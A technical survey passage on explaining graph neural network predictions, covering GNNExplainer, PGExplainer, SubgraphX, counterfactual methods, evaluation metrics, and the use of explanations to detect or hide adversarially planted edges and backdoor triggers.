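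The last step turns the scores into a subgraph. Ying and colleagues use the highest threshold that keeps a chosen minimum size, then take the connected part that contains the target node. They set the minimum size to 10 for real graphs and to the size of the correct answer for synthetic graphs, although that size is unknown in practice.

### PGExplainer: one network for all predictions

GNNExplainer starts again for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead train one small network that predicts masks for any node or graph. Their method, PGExplainer, uses the vectors $z$ that the GNN has already computed. To explain node $v$, it scores the edge between $i$ and $j$ as

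$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\big([z_i;\, z_j;\, z_v]\big),$$

where MLP is the small network and the semicolons join the three vectors end to end. Including $z_v$ allows the same edge to matter for one node and not for another. For graph classification, PGExplainer leaves $z_v$ out.

During training, it treats each edge as present with probability $\sigma(\omega_{ij})$. A random choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so PGExplainer draws a number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 and computes a soft version of the choice:

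$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right).$$

If $\omega_{ij}=1$ and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.1, drawing $\epsilon=0.4$ gives an edge weight of 0.997, and drawing $\epsilon=0.2$ gives 0.02. Lower temperatures bring the weights closer to 0 or 1. The training loss compares the GNN's predictions on the sampled graphs with those on the full graphs, and adds size and entropy penalties like those in GNNExplainer. Luo and colleagues also describe a penalty for exceeding a fixed number of edges and another that favours connected explanations, but they used neither in their comparisons.

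Once trained, PGExplainer explained new cases up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer. The quality of its masks for new nodes is limited by how well its small network generalises. PGExplainer also does not score features.

### SubgraphX: Shapley values and tree search

The top edges from either method can form separate fragments. SubgraphX, from Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, considers only connected subgraphs. It starts from the whole graph, or from the computation graph of a node, and removes one node at a time until few enough remain. Trying every sequence of removals would take too long, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows a path of removals and records how good the final subgraph was. At each step it chooses the removal $a$ with the highest

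$$Q(a) + \lambda R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1+C(a)}.$$

$Q(a)$ is the average score of the subgraphs reached through $a$ so far, $R(a)$ is the score of the subgraph that $a$ directly produces, and $C(a)$ counts how often the search has chosen $a$. The second term favours promising removals that the search has rarely tried. Yuan and colleagues ran 20 searches per explanation.

The score of a subgraph is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a total gain among players. The subgraph $G_i$ is one player and each surrounding node is another. With $P$ as the set of players and $f$ as the model's probability for the predicted class, the Shapley value is

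$$\phi(G_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq P\setminus\{G_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\big[f(S\cup\{G_i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

The Shapley value of $G_i$ is the average amount that $G_i$ adds when the players join in random order. SubgraphX estimates it from 100 random groups of players and ignores nodes too far away to interact with the subgraph.

For the toy model, let $f$ be the mean score, and delete the edge to any neighbour that has not joined. If $u$ joins first, the mean rises from 0.2 to 0.6. If $u$ joins after $v$, it rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The Shapley value of $u$ is the average of these two increases, 0.3, and the same calculation gives 0.1 for $v$. SubgraphX, however, keeps the edges and sets the features of absent nodes to zero, because GNNs are sensitive to changes in structure. Absent neighbours then still count in the average, which changes the values to 0.33 for $u$ and 0.2 for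 $v$.

On 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each, SubgraphX took 78 seconds per molecule. GNNExplainer took 16 seconds, and PGExplainer took 0.02 seconds after 362 seconds of training. Removing SubgraphX's explanation changed the prediction by 0.55 on average, compared with 0.19 and 0.18 for the other two. Some of this advantage may come from the test, since SubgraphX chooses its subgraph by a similar measure. SubgraphX's running time can also rise steeply on dense graphs. *Robustness questions the interpretability of graph neural networks* (Lukyanov, Sazonov and colleagues, 2025) reports that it can take one to three days to explain a single node in Amazon Photo or Amazon Computers.

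### Gradients, GraphMask and Zorro

Gradient methods need much less computation, because a single backward pass through the model gives how fast the prediction changes with each edge weight or feature. In the toy model, the slope of the mean is 0.13 for the edge to $u$ and zero for the edge to $v$. But as in attacks, gradients predict the effect of deleting an edge poorly, and they nearly vanish when the model is very confident, so every edge can seem unimportant. Ying and colleagues argue that such problems are worse for graphs than for images.

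GraphMask resembles PGExplainer, but it trains its classifier to predict which edges the model does not need in each layer. An edge may matter in the first layer, where it carries a neighbour's features, and be unnecessary in the second. Zorro selects nodes and features one at a time and adds noise to the rest. It stops when the selected set reaches a level of fidelity chosen by the user (Lukyanov, Drobyshevskiy and colleagues, 2025, *Framework GNN-AID*), so the size of the explanation depends on that level.

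### The smallest change that flips the prediction

All the methods above give factual explanations, which identify the parts of a graph that support a prediction. Counterfactual explanations identify a small change that would alter it. If $\Delta$ is a set of edge changes and $A\oplus\Delta$ is the graph after making them, a counterfactual explainer looks for

$$\min_{\Delta} |\Delta| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(A\oplus\Delta, X)_v \ne f(A,X)_v,$$

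where $f$ now gives the predicted class. *CF-GNNExplainer* considers only edge deletions. In the toy example, no deletion changes the target's class, so a method of this kind would find no counterfactual.

*ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same limit with a dataset of loan decisions. An applicant gets a loan if her income is above 5 and she has more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 but only three connections, so the model rejects her. Adding a connection can reverse that decision, but deleting connections cannot.

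ATEX-CF therefore uses both additions and deletions, and finds promising additions with methods from adversarial attacks. An evasion attack solves almost the same problem, but a useful counterfactual must also be plausible. For example, adding a link to a billionaire might get Alice her loan, but it wouldn't give her any practical advice. ATEX-CF penalises the number of changes, large relative changes in a node's degree, and changes in how densely its neighbours are linked. Going from three connections to four adds $1/(1+3)=0.25$ to the degree penalty, while going from 30 to 31 adds only 0.03. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) compares methods that allow several types of edit.

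### Models that explain themselves, and explanations of a whole model

A self-explaining model produces its explanation as part of its prediction. ProtGNN learns prototypes, typical examples of each class, and classifies a graph by its similarity to them. The closest prototype is the explanation. GSAT learns a probability of keeping each edge and drops edges at random during training. A penalty pushes the model to keep only the information it needs, so the edges that keep high probabilities form the explanation.

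These explanations are directly connected to the calculation that produced the prediction, whereas a post-hoc mask is a separate estimate. But the owner must build and train a particular kind of model. ProtGNN, for example, needs an extra layer, and its public code handles only graph classification. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (Li, Geisler and colleagues, 2024) adds that self-explaining models usually have simple architectures and lose some accuracy.

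Other methods explain a whole model instead of one prediction. XGNN generates graph patterns that maximise the probability of a class, but these patterns may not occur in any real graph. GNNExplainer can summarise a class by aligning the explanations for several of its nodes and taking their median. The most recent, *GRAFT* (2026), audits GNNs through global feature attribution, which measures how much each feature matters to the model overall. Such an audit might reveal that a fraud model relies mostly on account age, which would be hard to see by explaining one account at a time. But an overall figure can hide that a feature matters a great deal for a few nodes and not at all for the rest.

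### Fidelity, sparsity, stability and consistency

There are two main ways to test an explanation against the model. One keeps only the explanation and the other removes it. If $f$ is the probability of the originally predicted class and $G_S$ is the explanation for graph $G$, the scores are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_- = \frac{1}{N}\sum |f(G) - f(G_S)|, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum \big(f(G) - f(G\setminus G_S)\big),$$

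averaged over $N$ cases. $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ is low if the explanation is sufficient for the prediction. $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ is high if the explanation is necessary for it.

A good explanation can have a poor $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ when the graph contains redundant evidence. In the toy example, keeping only the edge to $u$ leaves the probability at 0.95, so $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ is zero, the best possible value. Removing that edge lowers the probability only to 0.88 because $v$ also supports class A, so $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ is 0.07.

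Sparsity measures how small an explanation is, usually as $1-|E_S|/|E|$, the share of edges left out. Comparisons of fidelity should hold sparsity fixed, because a larger explanation usually preserves more of the prediction.

Stability compares the masks $M(G)$ and $M(G')$ for a graph and a slightly altered copy:

$$\mathrm{Stability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \|M(G)-M(G')\|_2.$$

With this formula, lower values mean a more stable explainer. Li and colleagues specify that the alterations should not affect the model's prediction, because an explanation ought to change if the prediction does. Testing with random noise measures the average change in the explanation, while an attacker can search for the alterations that change it most.

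Consistency concerns repeated runs on the same graph. One way to measure it is to run the explainer $R$ times and average the overlap between the sets of explanatory edges $E_r$ and $E_s$ from each pair of runs:

$$\mathrm{Consistency} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r<s}\frac{|E_r\cap E_s|}{|E_r\cup E_s|}.$$

An explainer that ignored the model and always returned the same edges would score perfectly on both stability and consistency, so neither measure shows that an explanation is correct.

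Papers also disagree about which direction is good. Suppose a graph has ten edges and the model gives its class a probability of 0.95. An explanation with two of the edges gives 0.90 on its own, and the other eight edges give 0.40. Two papers would report this explanation as follows:

| Score | Yuan and colleagues | Lukyanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.55 (change after removing the explanation; higher is better) | 0.05 (change after keeping only the explanation; lower is better) |
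| Sparsity | 0.8 (higher means a smaller explanation) | 0.2 (lower means a smaller explanation) |

Papers also describe sparsity inconsistently. Lukyanov and colleagues define it as the percentage of features excluded, but their formula counts the features included, those with a non-zero mask value. Yuan and colleagues call it the fraction identified as important, but add that high values mean small explanations. A mask from a sigmoid function never reaches exactly zero, so counting non-zero values is informative only after applying a cut-off. Anyone comparing results across papers should therefore check the formulas and, if possible, the code.

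### Comparing explanations with a planted motif

Fidelity can be measured without knowing the correct explanation, but synthetic graphs can be built so that it is known. For the BA-Shapes dataset, Ying and colleagues attached 80 five-node "houses" to a random graph of 300 nodes and labelled each node by its position in a house, or as outside one. The edges of a house should then explain the labels of its nodes. Researchers usually score an explanation with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the house has a higher mask value than a randomly chosen edge outside it. Random mask values give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

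GNNExplainer beat gradients and attention weights by 17.1% on average in these tests. PGExplainer later improved on the best earlier result by up to 13.0% for node classification and 24.7% for graph classification. These gains show that the methods are better at finding motifs, but a GNN may not use a motif as its designers expect. In the BA-2motifs dataset, each graph contains either a house or a five-node cycle. The house has one more edge than the cycle, so a model might learn to count edges without recognising either shape. A faithful explanation of that model would not single out the motif. *GInX-Eval* (2023) likewise warns that an explanation can match the expected answer without being faithful to the model.

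Researchers may disagree about what a correct explanation is for real data. Yuan and colleagues counted it as a success when SubgraphX identified carbon rings in mutagenic molecules. Luo and colleagues treated carbon rings as uninformative because they occur in both classes, and accepted only the nitrogen groups NO₂ and NH₂. An explanation that highlights carbon rings could therefore be scored as correct in one paper and wrong in the other. The two papers also used different datasets. Luo and colleagues used the larger Mutagenicity dataset but called it MUTAG.

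### When a masked graph resembles nothing in the training data

Both fidelity scores require the model to classify a graph with pieces missing. If a GNN was trained only on whole molecules with around 18 atoms, its output for an isolated three-atom group may be almost arbitrary. A large change in the prediction might mean that the removed part was important, or that the remaining graph is unlike the graphs the model was trained on. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem. It also affects explainers such as GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which learn their masks from the model's output on masked graphs.

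*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) compares the true motif in an example from BA-2motifs with a deliberately wrong explanation that contains no information about the label. The two had similar $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ scores, and the wrong explanation had the better $\mathrm{Fid}_-$. The paper's modified scores, which remove a random share of the edges instead of all of them, ranked the true motif higher on $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ and on the combined score.

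Another remedy is to train a second GNN on graphs with randomly deleted edges and use it to judge the explanations. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), which explains predicted links in knowledge graphs, adopts this idea but notes that deleting edges uniformly may not suit graphs whose explanations are small and local. A more basic problem is that the second model may use different evidence from the model being explained.

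In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) score explanations by training new GNNs on the explanatory subgraphs alone and testing them on data that differs from the training data. They argue that an explanation containing the true causes of a label should still work when other conditions change, and validate the score with 11,200 combinations of models. The score measures whether an explanation captures what causes the label, which may not be what the original model relied on. If that model used a misleading shortcut, an explanation that correctly exposed the shortcut would score badly.

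OAR (Out-Of-Distribution-resistant Adversarial Robustness) keeps the explanation in place and changes the rest of the graph. Fang, Liu and colleagues, who introduced it in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, reason that if the explanation contains what the model relies on, changes elsewhere should rarely alter the prediction. The score has three steps:

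1. Define an explanation's robustness as the smallest change to the rest of the graph that alters the prediction.
2. Because this is hard to compute, generate random changes to the rest of the graph instead and record the model's prediction for each resulting graph.
3. Average the predictions, giving less weight to graphs that look unlike the original data.

For the third step, OAR uses an autoencoder trained on the dataset, which reconstructs familiar graphs well and unusual ones badly. Suppose the probability of the original class is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 for three altered graphs, and the third graph looks so unusual that it gets a weight of 0.1 while the others get 1. The weighted average is 0.82, compared with 0.63 without weights. A faster version, SimOAR, leaves out the autoencoder and, according to Fang and colleagues, loses only a little performance.

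OAR keeps the tested graphs closer to the training data, but it depends on how well the autoencoder detects unusual graphs. Random changes can also miss the few that would alter the prediction, so a high OAR score does not prove that the rest of the graph is irrelevant.

### How an almost empty explanation scores well

An edge mask leaves the node features intact. If the model can classify a node from the node's own features, almost any set of edges will preserve the prediction, including none. Suppose the target in the toy example has a score of 1.5 instead of 0.2, while $u$ and $v$ still have scores of 1 and 0.6:

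| Edges kept | Mean score | Probability of A | Difference from the full graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ and $v$ | 1.03 | 0.994 | 0 |
| $u$ only | 1.25 | 0.998 | 0.004 |
| $v$ only | 1.05 | 0.995 | below 0.001 |
| None | 1.50 | 0.999 | 0.005 |

The empty explanation has a nearly perfect $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ and the best possible sparsity, and it is in a way correct, because the model does not need the edges. But an explainer that must return a fixed number of edges will select some anyway, and their excellent $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ will make them look important.

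This could be common in citation networks, where a paper's words alone are often enough to classify it. The standard motif datasets are unlikely to reveal the problem, because nodes in BA-Shapes and BA-2motifs have no informative features. OAR does not solve it either, because it changes only the edges outside the explanation. A prediction that depends on the node's own features will stay the same whichever edges the explanation contains.

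$\mathrm{Fid}_+$ does reveal the problem. Removing both edges changes the probability by only 0.005, which shows that neither is necessary. Another check is to compare each explanation with an empty one and with the same number of random edges. If all three have similar fidelity, the edge scores contain little information about the prediction.

### GraphXAI and GraphFramEx

GraphXAI, from Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2023), tries to make comparisons of explanation methods more systematic. It generates synthetic graphs in which the number of motifs near a node determines its label, and researchers can vary properties such as homophily and how informative the features are. The generator is meant to avoid graphs where several explanations are equally correct, or where naming the nearest neighbours would match the motif. GraphXAI then measures explanations' overlap with the correct explanation,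 their faithfulness to the model, their stability, and whether they are equally good for different groups.

GraphFramEx, from Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), is designed to work without correct explanations. It first asks whether the user wants to explain the model's behaviour or the real-world label, because the score should use the predicted class in the first case and the true class in the second. It also distinguishes masks that keep fractional edge weights from those that keep or delete whole edges, and different ways of reducing a mask to a small explanation. It then combines the two fidelity scores into one, which with equal weights is

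$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Fid}_+\,(1-\mathrm{Fid}_-)}{\mathrm{Fid}_+ + (1-\mathrm{Fid}_-)}.$$

This average is high only if both parts are good. An explanation with $\mathrm{Fid}_+=0.8$ and $\mathrm{Fid}_-=0.1$ scores 0.85. In the example with the near-perfect empty explanation, naming both edges gives $\mathrm{Fid}_+=0.005$ and $\mathrm{Fid}_-=0$, for a score of 0.01. The combined score therefore exposes the problem, but it still uses masked graphs, so the out-of-distribution problem remains. It also penalises an explanation when the graph contains spare evidence for the prediction.

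### GNNExplainer on random graphs

In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) tested GNNExplainer on graphs whose differences are well understood. The first task was to distinguish two kinds of random graph with 300 nodes and an average of three links per node. An Erdős–Rényi graph places its links at random, so most nodes have similar numbers of links. A Barabási–Albert graph grows by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones, which produces a few large hubs.

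The second task used four real networks, ranging in size from a network of 500 airports to one of 20,906 parts of the internet, and 100 randomised versions of each network at each of three levels. The first level preserved only the numbers of nodes and links, the second also preserved every node's degree, and the third also preserved which degrees tend to be linked. The models had to identify the level of each randomised version.

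Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov trained GCN, GAT and GIN models with one to four layers. Each node had four features: its degree, the average degree of its neighbours, its clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked) and its core number. The core number is the largest $k$ for which the node belongs to a group whose members all have at least $k$ neighbours within the group. GNNExplainer then scored the importance of each feature between 0 and 1. They repeated the tests with vectors of 16 values inside the model and with a different random seed.

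Every model reached 100% accuracy, but the importance scores varied with the architecture, the number of layers, the vector size and the seed. In the first task, degree, which they expected to matter most, often scored no higher than neighbour degree or core number, and only the clustering coefficient was consistently unimportant. They concluded that GNNExplainer's feature scores cannot support general claims about what distinguishes the classes.

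GNNExplainer's output may be correct despite the mismatch with theory. The standard construction of a Barabási–Albert graph adds each new node with a fixed number of links. If that number is three, almost every node has a core number of exactly 3, while core numbers in an Erdős–Rényi graph of the same density vary. A model could therefore separate the two classes almost perfectly by core number, and a high importance score for that feature would be correct.

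The variation between seeds is harder to dismiss, but Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge two possible causes. Training with a new seed can produce a model that uses different features, and the explanations should then differ. A new seed can also make GNNExplainer produce a different mask for the same model, which would be a failure of the explainer. Running GNNExplainer several times on one trained model would isolate the second cause. Until then, the study gives more reason to avoid generalising from one model's explanation than to doubt the explanation itself.

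## Using explanations to find weaknesses and planted edges

If an attacker changes a prediction by adding an edge, the new prediction should depend heavily on that edge, and an explainer should rank it near the top. In the first section's worked example, deleting the planted edge to $w$ raises the target's mean score by 0.9, from −0.3 back to 0.6. Deleting the edge to $u$ pushes the mean further below zero by 0.43, and deleting the edge to $v$ does so by 0.3. The planted edge therefore has the largest effect and is the only one that supports the new prediction.

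Someone who doubts a prediction could use an explainer to narrow thousands of edges down to a few worth checking. Attackers can use the same explainer to test whether the edges they add would stand out.

### How often explainers find planted edges

In *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations*, Fan, Jin and colleagues (2021) first tried using explanations to find planted edges. They used Nettack to add edges around target nodes in Cora and CiteSeer, which changed about 95% of the predictions. The planted edges tended to rank high in GNNExplainer's masks, especially at nodes with few neighbours.

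Fan and colleagues then compared several evasion attacks on a GCN. Each attack tried to move a node into a chosen wrong class and could add as many edges as the node already had. Afterwards, they took the 15 edges that GNNExplainer scored highest and measured recall, the share of the planted edges that were among those 15. They also measured NDCG, which is 100% if the planted edges are at the top of the list and falls as they move down or out of it.

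| Graph | Measure | Random | FGA | Nettack | GEAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | Attack success | 54% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| | Recall | 64% | 75% | 66% | 64% |
| | NDCG | 39% | 47% | 38% | 36% |
| Cora | Attack success | 63% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Recall | 55% | 73% | 64% | 65% |
| | NDCG | 34% | 43% | 36% | 36% |
| ACM | Attack success | 64% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| | Recall | 34% | 38% | 44% | 38% |
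| | NDCG | 37% | 38% | 47% | 24% |

ACM is a graph of papers linked by shared authors. The FGA column is for a version of FGA that aims at the chosen class. The random attack links the target to random nodes of that class.

On Cora and CiteSeer, about three-quarters of the edges that FGA planted were in the top 15. A typical list held about two planted edges and 13 genuine ones, so an inspector would still need a way to tell them apart. Random edges also had a surprisingly high recall of 55–64%. For some of them the high rank was justified, since they changed more than half of the predictions. But 15 edges can also cover much of the neighbourhood of a node with few links, so a planted edge may be in the top 15 without being very important.

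### GEAttack: avoiding the explainer

GEAttack, which Fan and colleagues designed, tries to change the prediction and keep its own edges out of the explanation. These aims conflict, because an edge that changes the prediction is important for that very reason. However, many different edges can change a prediction, and the attacker can choose the ones that GNNExplainer scores lowest. For a target node $v$ and a chosen wrong class $\hat{y}$, GEAttack solves

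$$\min_{\hat{A}}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}}\big(f(\hat{A},X)_v,\hat{y}\big) + \lambda \sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(v)} M^{(T)}_{vj} B_{vj}.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy for the wrong class, so lowering it makes the model more likely to predict that class. The second adds up the mask values on the planted edges. $B_{vj}$ is 1 if $v$ and $j$ had no edge between them in the clean graph and 0 if they did, so genuine edges can keep high mask values.

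The mask comes from a second, inner problem. GEAttack imitates GNNExplainer by taking $T$ steps of gradient descent on the explainer's loss:

$$M^{(t)} = M^{(t-1)} - \eta\,\nabla_{M^{(t-1)}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{Explainer}}\big(\hat{A},M^{(t-1)}\big).$$

Every step depends on the altered graph $\hat{A}$, so GEAttack can differentiate back through the steps, much as Metattack differentiates through training. It adds the edge that ranks highest by gradient and repeats until the budget runs out. Fewer than three inner steps were enough for good results, although GNNExplainer takes hundreds. In the published pseudocode, the penalty no longer applies to an edge once GEAttack has added it, so later additions could make an earlier one more visible.

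GEAttack moved every target into the chosen class, although Fan and colleagues tested it only on targets that FGA could already misclassify. It hid its planted edges much better on ACM, where its NDCG was about half of Nettack's. On Cora and CiteSeer, it improved clearly on FGA but hardly on Nettack, which isn't designed to evade an explainer. About two-thirds of GEAttack's edges on those two graphs still ranked in the explainer's top 15, so an inspector who checked all 15 would find most of them.

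Fan and colleagues tried a simpler change to FGA, which stopped it from linking the target to any node already in the explanation. This failed, as recall on Cora and CiteSeer stayed at 72–74%. A new edge becomes important through its own effect, regardless of which nodes were in the old explanation.

PGExplainer was worse at detecting planted edges. On CiteSeer, its 15 top-ranked edges included about 40% of the edges planted by FGA or Nettack, 29% of those planted by a version of GEAttack adapted to it, and 27% of random edges. Hiding edges can also make an attack less successful. On Cora, GEAttack against GNNExplainer succeeded on every target with $\lambda=20$ but on only 95% with $\lambda=50$.

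### Why a clean explanation does not prove a clean graph

An edge mask scores only the edges that are present, so it cannot reveal a deleted edge. In an earlier example, deleting the edge to one of a target's two neighbours changed the prediction. The explainer can then score only the edge to the other neighbour, which is genuine.

Planted edges can also hide one another. If the attacker in the worked example adds two nodes like $w$, each with a score of −3, the mean falls to −0.84. Either planted edge alone is enough for the toy model to predict the new class with near certainty, so GNNExplainer's size penalty favours keeping just one. Deleting that edge raises the mean only to −0.3, and the prediction stays wrong. Running the explainer again would expose the second edge, so inspection works better when repeated.

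Poisoning is harder to trace. When Metattack altered Cora-ML, nearly all the damage came from the weights the model learned from the altered graph. An explainer searches only the computation graph of the node whose prediction looks wrong, and the planted edges responsible may lie outside it. The explainer also holds the weights fixed, so it cannot show which training edges produced them.

Explainers may also work less well on attacked graphs. Li and colleagues describe an earlier study, V-InFoR, which tested six explainers on graphs where an attack had changed the prediction by altering at most 10% of the edges, and found that they were not robust to these changes. An attacker can also distort an explanation without changing the prediction, in which case nobody may think to inspect the explanation.

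A suspicious edge is easier to interpret than a clean explanation because an inspector can delete the edge and run the model again. If the earlier prediction returns, the model depended on that edge. This doesn't prove that an attacker added it, since a correct prediction can also depend on one genuine edge. The inspector needs other evidence, such as when the edge appeared or whether the two accounts it connects have had any other contact.

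### Counterfactual explanations and evasion attacks

A counterfactual explainer and an evasion attack both look for a small change to the graph that alters a prediction. Zhang and colleagues note that Freiesleben examined this overlap in 2022 for models with independent input features. In a graph, one changed edge can affect many nodes through message passing, which makes it harder to find changes that are both effective and realistic.

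| | Counterfactual explanation | Evasion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show a person what would change the result | Make the model wrong |
| Starting point | The model's prediction, right or wrong | Usually a correct prediction |
| Usual edits | Mostly deletions | Mostly additions |
| Number of edits | As few as possible | Anything within the budget |
| Plausibility | The change should make sense to the user | The change should escape notice |

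Zhang and colleagues use a simplified model to show why deletions often fail. A node's score for its predicted class is

$$s_v = b_v + \sum_{u\in\mathcal{N}(v)} w_{vu}r_u,$$

where $b_v$ comes from the node's own features and each neighbour $u$ contributes $w_{vu}r_u$. The prediction changes when the score is no longer positive. If all the neighbours belong to the predicted class, none of their contributions is negative. Suppose $b_v$ plus the smallest contribution is still positive. Then no set of deletions can change the prediction while at least one neighbour remains. If each available addition lowers the score by at least $\gamma$, however, $\lceil s_v/\gamma\rceil$ additions are enough. With a score of 0.9 and $\gamma=0.4$, that is three edges. The model leaves out the averaging in a GCN, and it assumes that suitable nodes exist to link to.

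Experiments also suggest that deleting edges is a limited way to find counterfactuals, though how limited is unclear. In one test on Cora, CF-GNNExplainer, which only deletes edges, found a counterfactual for 54 of 280 correctly classified nodes and 76 of 220 misclassified ones, or 26% overall. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison on the same graph, it succeeded on 49% of nodes. Its failures therefore partly reflect the settings or the choice of nodes, and a failed search doesn't prove that no counterfactual exists.

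### ATEX-CF: building explanations from attacks

In ATEX-CF (Zhang et al., February 2026), the candidate changes to the graph are deleting existing edges up to one step beyond the model's reach and adding edges that the GOttack attack proposes.

Each candidate gets a number between −1 and 1. Values above 0.5 mean adding the edge, values below −0.5 mean deleting it, and anything between leaves the graph unchanged. If too many edits qualify, ATEX-CF keeps those with the largest absolute values. This rounding has no useful gradient, so ATEX-CF ignores it when computing the gradients that update the numbers. The loss rewards a changed prediction and includes the penalties described earlier. Finally, ATEX-CF tries removing each edit, starting with the least important, and restores any that are needed to keep the new prediction.

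Zhang and colleagues compared ATEX-CF with nine other methods, allowing at most five edits. These are some of the results for a GCN on Cora:

| Method | Predictions changed | Edges added | Edges deleted | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | 49% | 0 | 1.70 | 0.64 |
| C2Explainer | 61% | 0.58 | 1.37 | 0.68 |
| Nettack | 53% | 3.86 | 1.14 | 0.13 |
| GOttack | 53% | 4.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
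| ATEX-CF | 72% | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The edge counts are averages over successful cases. C2Explainer is another counterfactual method that can both add and delete edges.

ATEX-CF also did well on larger and heterophilous graphs. It changed 90% of predictions on OGB-arXiv with an average of 1.20 edits. On Chameleon it changed 84%, compared with 52% for the next best method, but it was slow, taking over two minutes per node. On one synthetic graph, C2Explainer changed 74% of predictions and ATEX-CF changed 58%, but C2Explainer needed more than twice as many edits.

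Some of ATEX-CF's advantage comes from how the methods were set up. Nettack and GOttack always used all five edits, even if fewer would have worked, while ATEX-CF removed unnecessary ones. The plausibility score uses the same penalties on degree and clustering that ATEX-CF minimises, so ATEX-CF should score well on it. The share of predictions changed is more informative, although it includes changes that correct an error.

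Two further tests on Cora indicate that the attack's candidates matter. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GOttack's candidates with random ones, the share of predictions changed fell from 69% to 46%. With Nettack's candidates the share was 67%, so the choice between these two attacks made little difference. When the researchers made each addition use so much of the budget that only deletions were possible, the share fell from 69% to 43%.

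An attacker could also use ATEX-CF's edits, so they are useful for testing robustness. A model that resists Nettack may still be vulnerable to a counterfactual search that both adds and deletes edges.

Zhang and colleagues also hypothesise that the edges an attack adds resemble the counterfactual explanation of the original prediction. Their experiment instead compared the added edges with GNNExplainer's explanations of the altered graphs, after attacking 280 correctly classified Cora nodes with GOttack. One measure of shared structure, from 0 to 1, averaged 0.33 when the attack succeeded and 0.24 when it failed. This suggests that explanations point towards planted edges more often when those edges have changed the prediction, although the overlap is modest even then. The result is better evidence for using explanations to find planted edges than for the hypothesis.

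### Choosing where a backdoor trigger goes

A backdoor attacker must choose which part of each poisoned graph to replace with the trigger. Xu, Xue and Picek (2021), in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, used GNNExplainer to rank each graph's nodes by importance. They then rewired the most important nodes, the least important ones or a random selection into the trigger pattern. They put a trigger one-fifth the size of an average graph in 5% of the training graphs.

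With a GIN on the Mutagenicity dataset, the trigger worked on 97.7% of test graphs when it replaced the least important nodes, 98.2% with random nodes and 93.7% with the most important ones. With GraphSAGE, the figures were 82.2%, 79.7% and 73.6%. A similar test for node classification used a set of altered features as the trigger and another explainer, GraphLIME, to rank the features. On Cora, the trigger worked on 84–86% of nodes with all three choices.

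Choosing the least important nodes therefore worked about as well as choosing at random. Xu and colleagues argue that it makes the trigger harder to detect, but they did not test this against a detector. This may not hold, because they measured importance in a model trained on clean data. A model trained on the poisoned data learns to rely on the trigger, so an explainer applied to that model might rank the trigger highly wherever it is. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) returns to choosing nodes at random for graph classification, but still uses importance to choose features for node classification.

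### Finding triggers with explanations and rules

Because a backdoored model relies on the trigger, explanations can help defenders find it. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*, Jiang and Li (2022) found that explanations of backdoored graphs differ from those of clean graphs on measures such as fidelity. They use this difference to flag suspicious graphs, then treat the most important subgraph as the likely trigger. *DMGNN* (2024) uses counterfactual explanations. A graph can have several, and deleting the wrong one may leave part of the trigger behind, so DMGNN tries to select the one that best matches the trigger.

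GNN-Infer, from Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, searches for rules that cover many predictions:

1. Run GNNExplainer on the dataset and collect the small structures that appear most often in its explanations.
2. For each structure, convert the GNN into an equivalent ordinary neural network. This is possible because the same nodes always exchange messages once the structure is fixed.
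3. Use an existing tool to infer rules that link conditions on the features to a prediction.
4. Extend each rule to any graph that contains the structure, and add conditions where the surrounding nodes can change the result.

For example, one test model imitates a search that spreads from visited nodes to their neighbours. For a node with one neighbour, step 3 might give the rule that the node stays unvisited if both it and its neighbour are unvisited. In a larger graph, this rule fails if another neighbour has been visited, so step 4 adds the condition that no neighbour has been visited. Existing software can verify a rule for a fixed structure, but the extended rules are only likely to hold. On models with 13 known rules, GNN-Infer recovered eight and approximated the other five.

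Nguyen and colleagues find backdoors by looking for rules with three properties. Such a rule applies to few training examples, because attackers poison only a small number. It applies far less often in a clean test set, which should contain no triggers. When it conflicts with ordinary rules, the model's predictions follow it at least 80% of the time on average. GNN-Infer then deletes the edges of any subgraph that matches such a rule.

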